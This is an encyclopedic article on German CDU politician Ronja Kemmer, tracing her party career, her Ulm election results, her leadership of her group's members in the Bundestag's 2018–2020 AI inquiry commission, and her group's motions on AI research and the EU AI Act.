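# Ronja Kemmer: career and AI policy work in the Bundestag and Baden-Württemberg

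## Education, party career and entry into the Bundestag

Ronja Kemmer, born in Esslingen am Neckar on 3 May 1989, is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the country's main centre-right party. She sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from 27 December 2014 to 21 May 2026. Since May 2026 she has directed digital policy for the state of Baden-Württemberg from its interior ministry in Stuttgart. *Digitale Verwaltung*, an August 2026 article in the Stuttgarter Nachrichten, describes her task as digitalising the state's administration. The state's digital policy website lists her as Chief Digital Officer. *LÄND of GovTech* (Hradezky, 2026), published on the same website, announced a conference on digitalising the administration.

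Kemmer matters to AI policy because the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), repeatedly gave her their parliamentary posts in that field. She led their members in the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI from 2018 to 2020, coordinated their work in the digital committee from December 2021 to February 2025, and then became a deputy leader of their parliamentary group, with research and digital policy in her portfolio. None of these posts came with a ministry or a budget, and what she could do in them depended on how the Bundestag divides its work.

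### Seats, groups and committees

A German voter has two votes in a federal election. The first is for a candidate in one of 299 constituencies, and the candidate with the most votes there wins. The second is for a party's list of candidates for the state, and these votes determine how many seats each party gets overall. A party's seats go first to its constituency winners and then to its list candidates, in list order. Since the 2025 election, a constituency winner takes a seat only if the party's second votes in the state entitle it to enough seats, and some winners have gone without one. A seat won in a constituency is called a direct mandate and carries the same powers as a list seat. To get a list seat, a candidate depends on the state party for a good place on the list, while a constituency candidate needs the local party's nomination and then enough votes in the constituency.

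Members of one party, or of parties that do not compete with each other, form a parliamentary group in the Bundestag. The CSU runs only in Bavaria and the CDU everywhere else, so they form a single CDU/CSU group, also called the Union. Groups matter more than individual members in nearly all of the Bundestag's work. They introduce bills and divide committee seats and speaking time in proportion to their size, and their members usually vote together.

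Most of the Bundestag's detailed work happens in committees, which go through bills, question ministers, hear outside experts and recommend decisions to the full house. In each committee, a parliamentary group picks one member as its Obfrau (masculine: Obmann), who coordinates the group's other members there and negotiates with the other groups' Obleute over matters such as the agenda and the timing of hearings. In an English version of her CV, Kemmer translates the word as "spokesperson", which leaves out the negotiating. An Obfrau has real influence over what a committee takes up, but she has only one vote and defends a position her group has agreed on, so it is often hard to tell afterwards how much of a result was hers.

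### Studies and party offices

Kemmer is an economist by training. She finished school in June 2008 and spent a voluntary social year at the Furtbach hospital in Stuttgart. From October 2009 to August 2013 she studied for a bachelor's degree in economics and business administration at the University of Tübingen, and partly at Lund University in Sweden. She then took a double master's degree in economics at Hohenheim, in Stuttgart, and Pavia, in Italy, from September 2013 to November 2015. These dates come from the CV she published in February 2026. While studying, she also worked for a member of Baden-Württemberg's state parliament from September 2012 to September 2014. She completed her master's degree almost a year after becoming a member of the Bundestag.

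Kemmer joined the Junge Union, the youth organisation of the CDU and CSU, in September 2009 and the CDU a year later. From November 2012 to October 2014 she was state chair of the Ring Christlich-Demokratischer Studenten, the Christian Democratic students' association. She joined the state executive of the Junge Union in April 2014. When a Bundestag seat became vacant at the end of that year, she also had experience working in a legislator's office, but had not had a career outside politics and the university.

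Kemmer took on more party offices after entering parliament. From 2015 to 2019 she sat on the federal executive of the Frauen Union, the CDU's women's organisation, and over roughly the same period she was on the board of the CDU's regional association for Württemberg-Hohenzollern. She was also a member of the Junge Union's national council from November 2017 to February 2019. Such posts are ordinary steps for an ambitious young member, and they brought her contacts more than power.

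After the CDU lost the chancellorship in 2021, Kemmer joined the presidium of the state party that November and the federal presidium in January 2022, at 32. The federal presidium is a small circle around the party leader that prepares the decisions of the larger federal executive. The party congress that chose the new presidium also confirmed Friedrich Merz as leader, and Sophie Garbe, in *Der Spiegel*, treated the new line-up as a gain in influence for the Junge Union. Kemmer stayed in the presidium until February 2026, through nearly all of the CDU's time in opposition and Merz's first months as chancellor. Her CV also lists her as chair of the Junge Gruppe, the caucus of the CDU/CSU group's younger members, from December 2021 to February 2025.

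She took over the CDU's district association for Ulm and the surrounding Alb-Donau district in 2023. The month is December in her German CV and an English one, Kemmer (2025), but February in a later English version. In December 2025 she became a deputy chair of the CDU in Baden-Württemberg, whose leader, Manuel Hagel, is now the interior minister she works under. That month she also became chair of the federal party's expert committee on the digital state.

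### How Ronja Schmitt entered parliament in 2014

Kemmer entered the Bundestag mid-term under her birth name, Ronja Schmitt. At the September 2013 election, two CDU candidates had won their constituencies: Andreas Schockenhoff in Ravensburg, in the south of Baden-Württemberg, and Annette Schavan, a former federal minister for education and research, in Ulm, with 52.1 per cent of the vote.

Schavan gave up her seat on 30 June 2014, before becoming ambassador to the Holy See, and Waldemar Westermayer replaced her the next day. Schockenhoff died on 13 December 2014. Ronja Schmitt, aged 25, succeeded him on 27 December, according to the Bundestag's *Personelle Veränderungen im Laufe einer Wahlperiode* (2025), the parliament's register of departures and replacements.

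In Germany, when a party's constituency member dies or resigns, the seat passes to the next available candidate on that party's list in the same state, without a by-election. A more recent example appears in *Veränderungen im 21. Deutschen Bundestag*, the federal returning officer's list of membership changes. Henning Otte, who had won constituency 44 in Lower Saxony for the CDU, gave up his seat in 2025, and Reza Asghari, number 14 on the CDU's list in that state, took it over on 10 June. The successor does not inherit the direct mandate, so the constituency has no directly elected member until the next general election.

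Kemmer was a list member for Baden-Württemberg from December 2014 until the 2017 election, and the directly elected member for Ulm after it. Her CV puts membership since December 2014, direct election and constituency 291, Ulm, on one line, which could easily suggest that she won Ulm in 2014. Schavan had won Ulm in 2013, Westermayer had already filled Schavan's seat, and Ulm did not vote for a federal member again until September 2017. Some biographies instead give Ravensburg as Kemmer's constituency from 2014 to 2017, presumably because Schockenhoff had held it. The Bundestag register does list her as Schockenhoff's successor, but under the rule on succession she could not have held a direct mandate in Ravensburg.

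In *Hello Ronja Kemmer!* (2021), an interview published by SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, the interviewer asked Kemmer what it had been like to be the youngest woman in the Bundestag. The setting was friendly, as she had joined the agency's supervisory board the previous September. Her first office in the Bundestag was as one of its secretaries, who sit beside the president during debates, keep the list of speakers and help count votes. She held it from March 2015 to November 2020.

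### Three elections in Ulm

The Ulm constituency consists of the city and the surrounding Alb-Donau district, and had about 324,000 inhabitants in 2019. The CDU has won it at every federal election since 1949, when its candidate was Ludwig Erhard, later chancellor. The party's nomination therefore largely decides who wins the seat, and Kemmer was its nominee in 2017, 2021 and 2025.

| Election | Kemmer's votes | Share | Runner-up | Lead in points | CDU share of second votes in Ulm |
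|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 74,849 | 42.7% | Hilde Mattheis (SPD), 20.2% | 22.5 | 37.0% |
| 2021 | 57,608 | 32.7% | Marcel Emmerich (Greens), 18.8% | 13.9 | 26.6% |
| 2025 | 73,229 | 38.8% | Daniel Rottmann (AfD), 18.5% | 20.3 | 33.9% |

None of the three races was close. Kemmer's share of the vote fell and rose with her party's, but she won by almost 14 points even in 2021, a very bad year for the CDU nationally. The runner-up was first from the Social Democrats (SPD), then the Greens, then the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Because the opposition was so divided, she could win comfortably with a third of the vote.

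She also ran about five or six points ahead of her party's list each time. Candidates of large parties generally do better than their lists, because supporters of small parties often give their first vote to someone who can win. In 2017, for example, the liberal Free Democrats got 11.5 per cent of second votes in Ulm, while their candidate got only 8.1 per cent of first votes. Kemmer's lead was somewhat larger than that of her predecessor, Schavan, who ran 3.5 points ahead of the list in 2013. Some of Kemmer's lead may reflect a personal following, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

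The seat meant that she no longer depended on a good list place and could spend time on a specialist subject that wins few votes. It also brought work unrelated to technology. In the interview with SPRIND, she said her job had two halves, representing the concerns of people in Ulm and doing specialist work in the committees, and that her constituency appointments in weeks without sittings covered every kind of social question. From June 2017 to July 2025 she was also president of the Red Cross district association in Ulm.

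### Notice outside digital policy

On 30 June 2017, Kemmer voted against opening marriage to same-sex couples, as did most of the CDU/CSU group, including Chancellor Angela Merkel. Merkel had let the group's members vote according to conscience. The bill passed with the votes of the other parties and a minority of the CDU/CSU.

In July 2020, *Der Spiegel* reported that Kemmer and two other members of the group, Wolfgang Stefinger and Christoph Ploß, had accepted an invitation to visit Oman for three days. Oman's embassy covered travel costs of 5,466 euros for each of them. In its headline, the magazine described the trip as flying business class to the bazaar at the sultanate's expense.

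In spring 2021 the CDU and CSU had to agree on one candidate for chancellor. The contenders were Armin Laschet, who led the CDU, and Markus Söder, who led the CSU and governed Bavaria. Veit Medick reported in *Der Spiegel* on 29 March that Kemmer was among the first CDU members of the Bundestag to publicly back Söder. She took a risk by opposing Laschet only two months after he was elected CDU leader. Laschet won the candidacy in April and lost the general election in September. Kemmer still joined the federal presidium the following January.

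### From European affairs to research and digital policy

Before she worked on technology policy, Kemmer sat on the committee on European affairs in her first term. The committee follows EU legislation and scrutinises the positions that the federal government takes in Brussels. It was a reasonable fit for an economist who had studied in Sweden and Italy, and the experience was useful in hindsight because the main German arguments over AI regulation in the 2020s concerned a European law.

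In the new term, she moved to two other committees in 2018. She served on Education, Research and Technology Assessment until 2021 and on Digital Agenda, later renamed, until 2025. Her speaker biography for the AI conference Rise of AI also listed her as a substitute member of the committee on economic affairs and energy. On paper, the digital committee was the weaker of her two main assignments, because other committees usually led on bills with a digital side while it gave an opinion. The research committee, by contrast, dealt directly with the ministry that funded much of Germany's AI research.

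On the digital committee, Kemmer became the CDU/CSU group's rapporteur on artificial intelligence, responsible for following the subject closely and advising colleagues on it. In September 2018 she also became the group's Obfrau in the new AI inquiry commission.

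## Leading the CDU/CSU members of the AI inquiry commission, 2018–2020

An inquiry commission (Enquete-Kommission) is a temporary body in which members of the Bundestag and outside experts study a large subject and write recommendations. It cannot introduce a bill, and neither the Bundestag nor the government has to follow its advice. As Obfrau, Kemmer could influence the commission's recommendations, but she had to rely on others to act on them.

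The AI inquiry commission began as a project of the governing coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD, which announced a commission on the opportunities and challenges of AI in a resolution of May 2018, available from the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the CSU's section of the joint group. The coalition wanted Germany to take the lead in AI innovation, and the commission's working title mentioned only "economic potential" alongside social responsibility. By the time the Bundestag debated the motion on 28 June, the Free Democrats (FDP) and the Left had become co-sponsors, and the title also covered social and ecological potential. Four CDU/CSU members spoke in that debate, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2018). Kemmer was not among them, but two of the four, Hansjörg Durz and Andreas Steier, later worked with her on the commission.

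The Greens wanted all the commission's meetings to be public. They argued that people would accept AI only if they trusted it, and that meeting in private was a bad start. The CDU/CSU and SPD voted the proposal down, as Lisa Brüßler reported in *Das Parlament*, the Bundestag's newspaper. The complaint about closed meetings came up again in 2020, when the commission had finished its work.

### How the commission worked

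The commission first met on 27 September 2018, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). It had 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 experts, who were full voting members. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired it.

The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists each of the commission's experts under a parliamentary group. The CDU/CSU had seven, including Susanne Dehmel, who belonged to the management of Bitkom, the digital industry's association. The SPD's experts included Lothar Schröder, who sat on the federal executive of the service workers' union ver.di until September 2019. Business and labour were therefore arguing inside the commission as well as lobbying it from outside.

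The commission divided the subject among six project groups, and each parliamentary group chaired one. Every project group had 13 full seats, five for the CDU/CSU and three for the SPD, so the two coalition partners had a majority whenever they agreed.

| Project group | Chair | Summary of results |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | December 2019 |
| The state | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Left) | December 2019 |
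| Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | December 2019 |
| Work, education and research | René Röspel (SPD) | September 2020 |
| Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | September 2020 |
| Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | September 2020 |

The project groups first agreed on their texts by majority. According to a note on the Bundestag's summary of the work group's results, the summary gives the majority view, and dissents would appear only in the final report. Members who disagreed could attach a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum) to that report, and other members could answer it there.

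The report appeared on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag printed paper 19/23700. Its roughly 800 pages consist of a framework report on matters common to all fields, followed by the six project group reports. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who compiled extracts from it for trade unionists, counted 94 meetings, 71 dissents and six replies to dissents. The number of dissents makes the commission look more divided than it was. In the plenary debate on 5 November, the AfD and the FDP both endorsed the report as a whole, although both had added dissents (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2020). Peter Felser of the AfD called the report the lowest common denominator of all the groups.

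### What Kemmer did as Obfrau

According to her CV, Ronja Kemmer led the commission's CDU/CSU members until October 2020. Her influence on the report is most likely to show in the work of the project group on business, which she chaired.

That group's interim results, in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), are mostly ideas for helping companies. Members discussed better conditions for start-ups, "sandboxes" where firms could try things out quickly, shared data spaces and a few very ambitious "moonshot" projects. A minority objected in a footnote that only AI that serves the common good deserves public support. Petra Sitte of the Left later told the plenary that the potential for conflict had been especially great in the groups on business and work.

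The group also called for more state money for start-ups, applied research and the spread of AI to medium-sized firms, according to a summary by Andreas Steier, one of the CDU members of the commission. It recommended a European data and cloud infrastructure based on open standards, for which the economics ministry had already launched a project called GAIA-X. These proposals fit the interest in innovation and competitiveness that Kemmer, in her interview with SPRIND, traced to her studies. But most CDU politicians who work on the economy would have asked for much the same, so they are weak evidence that she had a programme of her own.

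Kemmer also sat in the media group under Cotar. Its proposals included an independent body to help check where media content comes from and whether it is authentic.

Kemmer spoke when the Bundestag debated the interim results for an hour on 20 December 2019. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2019) lists her as the third speaker and the first of four from the CDU/CSU. Much of the argument before she spoke was about data. Röspel had said patients should have a say in how others use their health data, and Cotar had called for a revision of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When the commission presented its results to the public in autumn 2020, the Bundestag's programme allotted Kemmer, the FDP and the Left a total of fifteen minutes to sum up.

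Kemmer was on leave when the plenary debated the final report. Nadine Schön, a deputy leader of the CDU/CSU group, was its first speaker. She said the group had wanted an approach that started from the opportunities of AI and left room for experiments. It had also wanted to replace data minimisation, the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, with "data care", under which pools and trustees would make more data available while protecting the people concerned. Schön said the CDU/CSU had argued for this in a dissent. Kemmer had coordinated the group's work for two years and presumably agreed, though the wording is Schön's.

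### Recommendations on research, data, work and liability

The commission made more than 230 recommendations, according to Mario Brandenburg of the FDP. It addressed them to the Bundestag, the federal government, the states and the EU, and many were requests to fund, examine or clarify something.

The work group wanted long-term funding for studies of AI in real workplaces, including social and behavioural science. It had found little solid evidence, with only 6 per cent of German companies using AI in 2020 and another 22 per cent testing it or planning to. Christmann thought the report's best feature was its European outlook and considered the federal AI strategy too national by contrast.

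The data recommendations were more cautious than the CDU/CSU wanted. In the passages Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the commission wanted to keep the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, and to settle open legal questions partly through codes of conduct and certification. It suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying people in anonymised data should be a crime. It went further on health research and proposed letting patients release their data voluntarily, in stages, with the right to withdraw consent.

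The commission adopted much of what the unions wanted on work. The project group recommended that employees and their representatives help shape an AI system from when the employer defines its purpose, and that they gain a right to initiate training. It ran out of time on the future of social insurance and suggested that another body address it.

The advice on liability was more tentative. The mobility group considered liability mainly for self-driving vehicles, and advised lawmakers to work out first which existing rules they could use and only then where the law needed changing.

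### The dispute over regulation by risk

The members disagreed more sharply over whether the law should sort AI systems into risk classes and set duties for each class. The Data Ethics Commission, a separate advisory body to the federal government, had proposed five levels of "criticality" in 2019. The inquiry commission held a hearing on the subject on 10 February 2020. The agenda, in the Bundestag's *Mitteilung* (2020), lists risk classes alongside bias and the control of algorithms, and includes a talk by the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, one of the Left's experts.

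The work group then suggested that a model like the Data Ethics Commission's could help companies decide which AI systems to use in which workplaces, but it wanted the model to measure a system's benefits as well as its risks. The model would guide employers without imposing a legal duty on them.

In the framework report, the majority warned against treating all AI systems with suspicion and wanted to limit requirements to high-risk uses. It wanted transparency requirements to depend on how critical a system was in each case. The majority also asked Germany to press for a common EU approach to AI risks, building on a white paper the European Commission had published that February. This approach could include certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

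The CDU/CSU could accept most of this. Schön told the plenary that the group wanted rules based on the specific context in which someone uses AI, and opposed very fine distinctions between risk classes. The majority text already tied requirements to the individual case and exempted everything below high risk. The remaining dispute was over the number of risk classes. A scheme with several classes could impose duties on systems that a simple high-risk threshold would not cover.

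The FDP used one of its dissents to oppose all regulation in advance. Brandenburg argued that people can judge AI only once they have used it, and that Germany was behind in many areas. He compared regulating in advance to coming last in a race and demanding a speed limit for everyone else. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since EU rules would also bind American and Chinese companies that sell their systems in Europe.

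Sitte thought the commission had done too little. She said that risk-class models already existed for sensitive areas such as health care and finance, and that politicians now had to make decisions, with stricter rules where the risks were higher. Röspel, for the SPD, also wanted graded risk management and appealed to the precautionary principle. So the two coalition partners interpreted the compromise differently, though both had supported it.

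The Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), a motion by the CDU/CSU and SPD, set out the coalition's position on the EU white paper on 8 September, seven weeks before the commission finished its report. The EU AI Act later imposed duties according to risk, and Kemmer spent much of the following years arguing about the Act.

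### Human control and general AI

The commission treated safety mainly as a question of who decides and who is responsible for the result. It held in the framework report that only a human can bear responsibility. The work group wanted people to keep making personnel decisions. It also wanted employers to tell those affected when they use AI in personnel matters, for what purpose and with what data.

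The commission derived a stricter limit for public authorities from existing law. Citizens can challenge official decisions in court, and where an official has discretion, the court needs to know the reasons for the decision. Neural networks could not supply these reasons, so the commission concluded that authorities could not use them for discretionary decisions as long as the networks remained black boxes. Even where AI only advises officials, the commission thought its recommendations might need a legal basis if research showed that officials usually follow them.

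Members disagreed more openly about autonomous weapons. The commission called for their *Ächtung*, or proscription, the usual term in international negotiations. Sitte found this far too vague and wanted the government to demand an immediate ban.

The commission dealt only briefly with general AI. It noted that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how near one could ever come, and that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or realistic within a few years. This view was common in 2020 but has dated quickly, and it meant that none of the six project groups was assigned to consider much more capable systems. The CDU/CSU members seem to have had no separate position on this. Schön did not raise it in the plenary, and Steier's summary includes only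 the general principle on the subject that AI must serve people.

### Reception

Bitkom (2020) welcomed the report on the day it appeared. Its president, Achim Berg, called it a mammoth work and a lasting reference work. He rejected any demand for separate AI regulation and said that high-risk uses should come under each sector's existing rules. He also wanted data availability to replace data minimisation, a position close to the CDU/CSU's dissent. Because a member of Bitkom's management had helped write the report, the praise is worth little as an outside verdict. The association's objections are more informative because they show what the industry had failed to get.

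Schröder's assessment has the same weakness from the other side. He compared the report with 21 demands by ver.di and judged that it met 15 fully and four in part, but failed on state-supported part-time work for training and on whistleblower protection. Some of his marks are generous. He counted the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons as met, though Sitte complained that the commission had avoided the word "ban". He also counted the demand for compulsory checks before any use of AI as fully met, which is hard to reconcile with the framework report's call to limit requirements to high-risk uses.

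Several parties criticized the commission for meeting in secret. Sitte accused the majority of keeping the public out for at least a year and a half, until there were results to show, and said this must never happen again. The Greens and Brandenburg applauded. Christmann said online participation had come much too late, and Brandenburg regretted that two years of talking about high technology had produced 800 pages of paper. The commission opened most of its February 2020 hearing to the public, but by then it had published its first interim results.

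Schön saw the commission's effect on the public more favourably. She cited a survey in which two out of three people in Germany viewed AI positively, compared with about half when the commission began. She thought the commission's work had contributed to the change, but admitted it would be presumptuous to give it all the credit. Even a modest contribution is hard to establish, because people could watch so little of the commission's work.

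In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Hoffmann (2020) wrote that the commission had no convincing answers on what AI means for journalism, a topic covered by the media group, in which Kemmer sat. The medical researchers' association TMF (2019) welcomed the interim results on health and asked for quick talks on applying data protection rules uniformly across the country.

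It was also uncertain whether anyone would carry out the recommendations. Bitkom (2019) wanted work on them to start the day after the interim debate. In a Bundestag printed paper of March 2020, the Greens pressed the government to adopt proposals as they came and not wait for the final report. Kolbe eventually appealed to one specialist committee after another to read the report, which suggests that the commission had little power over what happened next.

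### The group's AI representative

By the time of the November debate, Ralph Brinkhaus, the chairman of the CDU/CSU group, had appointed Kemmer its representative for AI (KI-Beauftragte). Schön announced the appointment in her speech after praising Kemmer's work as Obfrau, and presented it as a sign that AI would remain a priority for the group in the coming years.

The appointment kept Kemmer in charge of AI for the group after the commission ended, and with it her post as Obfrau. It gave her a reason to speak for the group on AI whichever committee was dealing with it, but she is not known to have gained a vote or staff from it. She shared the subject with Steier, who remained the group's rapporteur on AI research. The career section of Kemmer's CV lists the post of Obfrau but not this title. Still, she had not spoken in the debate that set up the commission, and two years later her group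 put her forward as its representative on AI.

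## Positions on AI research, business and regulation, 2020–2025

Kemmer became the CDU/CSU group's AI representative in 2020, while her party was in government. In December 2021 the SPD, Greens and FDP formed a coalition without it. That month she became Obfrau in the digital committee and chair of the Junge Gruppe, and held both posts until February 2025, according to her CV, *Lebenslauf Ronja Kemmer* (2026). It is unclear how long she remained AI representative.

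As an Obfrau in opposition, Kemmer had less to bargain with. In November 2023 the coalition parties had 19 of the 34 full seats that the parliamentary groups held in the digital committee, according to the membership list in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). Kemmer could press for hearings and agenda time, but the coalition could vote down whatever her group proposed. The coalition opposed both AI motions her group introduced in 2023.

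### The argument of the SPRIND interview

Kemmer set out her own views in the interview with SPRIND of 31 May 2021, four months before the election. She argued that because Germany lacked raw materials, its prosperity had depended on developing new technologies early and earning money with them, and she thought it was losing this ability. German research was still very good, but its results took too long to become products. She said the MP3 player, for example, came from the Upper Palatinate in Bavaria, but an American company sold it to the world. In her view, Germany had largely missed the first phase of digitalisation and must not do the same with AI, blockchain and the internet of things.

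She partly blamed a German habit of wanting the state to regulate everything in advance, down to the last detail. She said this has its good sides but sometimes stifles innovation, which then happens elsewhere, so that Germany has to buy the product from abroad. She also said that founders leave because they cannot find enough money or the paperwork is too complicated.

The claim about regulation is the weakest part of the argument. The MP3 player doesn't show that advance regulation was at fault, and Kemmer named no rule that had driven an AI product out of the country. Lack of finance is at least as good an explanation, and there are others. Katharina Morik, a retired professor of computer science, told a Bundestag hearing in May 2024 that her best postdoctoral researchers had gone to America and founded companies there. She said they left because they could not get permanent contracts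 in Germany, and that venture capital had nothing to do with it (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung*, 2024).

Kemmer cited two figures to show how far Germany was behind. She said that 77 per cent of small and medium-sized companies had not yet invested in AI at all, which might soon put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. She also said that Germany ranked only 21st in the EU for digital public services in the European Commission's 2020 index, and that slow administration held up research institutes and start-ups too. Both figures predate ChatGPT and are too old to show where Germany stands in 2026. In a debate in October 2023, Michael Theurer, an FDP state secretary in the digital ministry, said that 15 per cent of German companies used AI, up from 9 per cent when the coalition took office (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023). His figure is not directly comparable with Kemmer's,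 because it covers AI use by companies in general and hers covers investment by smaller ones. Still, most companies were evidently not using AI two years after the interview.

Kemmer thought Germany alone had no chance against the United States and China in AI. She wanted the EU to expand high-performance computing jointly, build up expertise in semiconductors and attract scientists with research programmes that let them work in several member states. In Germany, she wanted earlier advice for scientists who might found a company, better data on start-ups, and spin-offs to count for more when research is evaluated. She did not mention any risks from AI itself.

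The CDU had led the federal government since 2005, so much of this was criticism of her own party's record. Her opponents repeatedly reminded the CDU/CSU of that after it went into opposition.

### The position paper of July 2023

On 4 July 2023, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion adopted its main statement on AI research and business, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft*. The six-page paper is largely about foundation models, large models that developers train on a great deal of data and can then adapt to many tasks. The group wrote that, according to many experts, Europe had only one competitive model, and that it risked depending heavily on American technology. The group gave the coalition credit for continuing the previous government's programmes but saw no new ideas.

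The first of the group's eight core demands concerned computing power. The group thought that building a new data centre would take too long, so it wanted to expand the existing supercomputing centres in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching, together with hessian.AI, a research centre in Hesse. Start-ups, smaller companies and open-source developers would get their own share of the computing capacity, without complicated applications or competition from other users.

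The group wanted the state to fund start-ups by acting as an "anchor customer" and ordering AI products before they were finished. The German Aerospace Center had already done this with rockets and quantum technology, in a programme worth 600 million euros. The group wanted SPRIND, on whose supervisory board Kemmer sat, to draw up the plan for AI.

The group's more speculative demands were for a cluster of neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain, and for support in combining AI with quantum computers. The group also wanted federal offices and educational institutions to run AI on their own servers, because staff were already using ChatGPT at work and could leak internal information. On skills, it asked for more recruitment abroad and long-term funding for the AI professorships that the previous government had created.

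The core demands do not cover data or regulation, although the group wrote in the same paper that the availability and quality of data were crucial. The group dealt with data and regulation in a separate motion on the EU AI Act of the same date.

In September the CDU/CSU-Fraktion turned the paper into a motion, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2023), printed paper 20/8414. Its nine numbered demands were nearly the same as the paper's. The group asked the government to meet them within the available budget, a common formula in such motions, although it also complained that the coalition planned to cut AI spending by almost a quarter.

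The motion then stayed in the research committee for months. The group asked for a hearing in October 2023 and sent two reminders in February, according to the Bundestag's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024). In April it used a rule that lets a group demand a report on a stalled motion. The SPD replied that the CDU/CSU could have discussed the motion in November, alongside the research ministry's own AI plan, and suspected the group of wanting publicity.

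### The hearing of 15 May 2024

The seven experts who spoke at the hearing broadly agreed that Germany had good AI research and needed more computing power for it. Morik and Ute Schmid, a professor in Bamberg, endorsed the motion's opening analysis. Schmid also thought it very sensible for the state to invest in computers that start-ups and universities could share, though she preferred a European strategy given how much American companies were spending.

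Several experts doubted that large AI models should be trained on the existing supercomputers. Boris Hollas, of the university of applied sciences in Dresden, said that training a large language model would occupy such a machine for weeks and stop other scientists from working. He favoured buying a dedicated AI computer, preferably in a country with cheaper electricity, and having companies use commercial cloud services. Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt also thought that AI models should not have to compete with weather models for computing time.

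Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI association, said that OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded project, had produced a model with seven billion parameters much later than planned because the computer in Jülich was not available. Nicole Büttner-Thiel, who spoke for the start-up association, knew of no start-up that used public supercomputers. Wolfgang Nagel of TU Dresden defended public supercomputing against Hollas, but he wanted several medium-sized facilities rather than a single AI computer for 450 million euros.

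Most of the objections concerned sharing, and the group had asked for separate resources for start-ups, so the objections weaken the motion less than they might seem to. But they undercut the motion's main reason for building on what already existed, which was speed.

Hollas's criticism of the more exotic hardware was harder to answer. The group had written in its position paper that neuromorphic computing would become *the* decisive game changer. Hollas said that neuromorphic chips and quantum computers were still research topics, and that nobody knew whether quantum computers would offer any advantage for AI.

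Morik instead wondered why the CDU/CSU had forgotten the successes of its own research minister, Anja Karliczek, under whom the AI competence centres had developed. She also complained that there was no mention of research on fairness, safety and saving resources. Thomas Jarzombek, who led for the CDU/CSU, summed up the opening statements as praise for Karliczek's strategy and criticism of the current government. That summary fits Bienert's statement reasonably well, but Schmid had spoken favourably of the research ministry's programmes since 2018 without distinguishing between the two governments.

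### How the committees voted

Six committees considered the motion on 12 June 2024, and all recommended rejecting it. The votes are in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024). The BSW in the table is a party that had split from the Left.

| Committee | For the motion | Against | Abstained or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
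| Research (lead committee) | CDU/CSU | SPD, Greens, FDP, Left, BSW | AfD abstained |
| Interior | CDU/CSU, BSW | SPD, Greens, FDP, Left | AfD abstained |
| Budget | CDU/CSU | SPD, Greens, FDP, AfD, Left | BSW absent |
| Economic affairs | CDU/CSU | SPD, Greens, FDP, Left | AfD abstained |
| Labour and social affairs | CDU/CSU | SPD, Greens, FDP, Left | AfD abstained, BSW absent |
| Digital | CDU/CSU | SPD, Greens, FDP, AfD, Left | none |

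Few opponents disputed the motion's aims. The SPD said that federal investment in AI had already risen from 85 million euros in 2020 to over 400 million, and asked how any further increase would be funded. The FDP found nothing new in the motion. The Greens pointed out that only half of the five billion euros the previous government had promised for AI had been spent. They also said the motion lacked a European perspective, although European cooperation had been central to Kemmer's interview. The AfD disliked having the state as anchor customer, and the BSW wanted to hear about wages and military uses.

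### Kemmer's share in these texts

The position paper names no individual authors, so it may not be Kemmer's own programme, although she held the group's posts in the field and had made some of the same points in 2021. The evidence on the motion suggests that Jarzombek took the lead. He was the group's rapporteur on it and questioned the experts at the hearing. Kemmer is not on the hearing's attendance list. The CDU/CSU speakers in the first plenary debate on the motion were Jarzombek, Nadine Schön and Katrin Staffler, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 125. Sitzung* (2023).

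Kemmer was Obfrau in one of the committees that advised on the motion, and a parliamentary group would normally consult its Obfrau on such a text, so she may well have contributed to it. These documents do not show how much of the wording, if any, came from her.

### The EU AI Act

Kemmer's part in the group's other motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), printed paper 20/7583, is easier to see. It also bears only the names of the group's leaders, Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt, but Kemmer presented it to the plenary on 13 October 2023. The Bundestag had planned the debate for 7 July and then took it off the agenda, as its *Abgesetzt* (2023) reported.

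By October the EU institutions were in their final negotiations, and the hardest question was what to do about general-purpose models. In December 2022 the member states' governments had agreed to leave generative AI largely out of the Act until the European Commission had studied the consequences. After ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament wrote rules for foundation models directly into its version in June 2023. In *KI-Verordnung* (2023), the SPD-Fraktion welcomed that version as a commitment to European values.

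The CDU/CSU accepted some rules for foundation models but wanted to limit them to the largest developers. Only companies on a list, drawn up by clear criteria, would have to document their models. Other developers would follow the rules for AI that is not high-risk. The group also wanted to drop the copyright duties, because it thought they belonged in the copyright directive.

The group also asked for a narrower definition of AI, wider exemptions for research and easier use of personal data to develop AI. It wanted to delete a compulsory assessment of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, arguing that the Act already covered this sufficiently.

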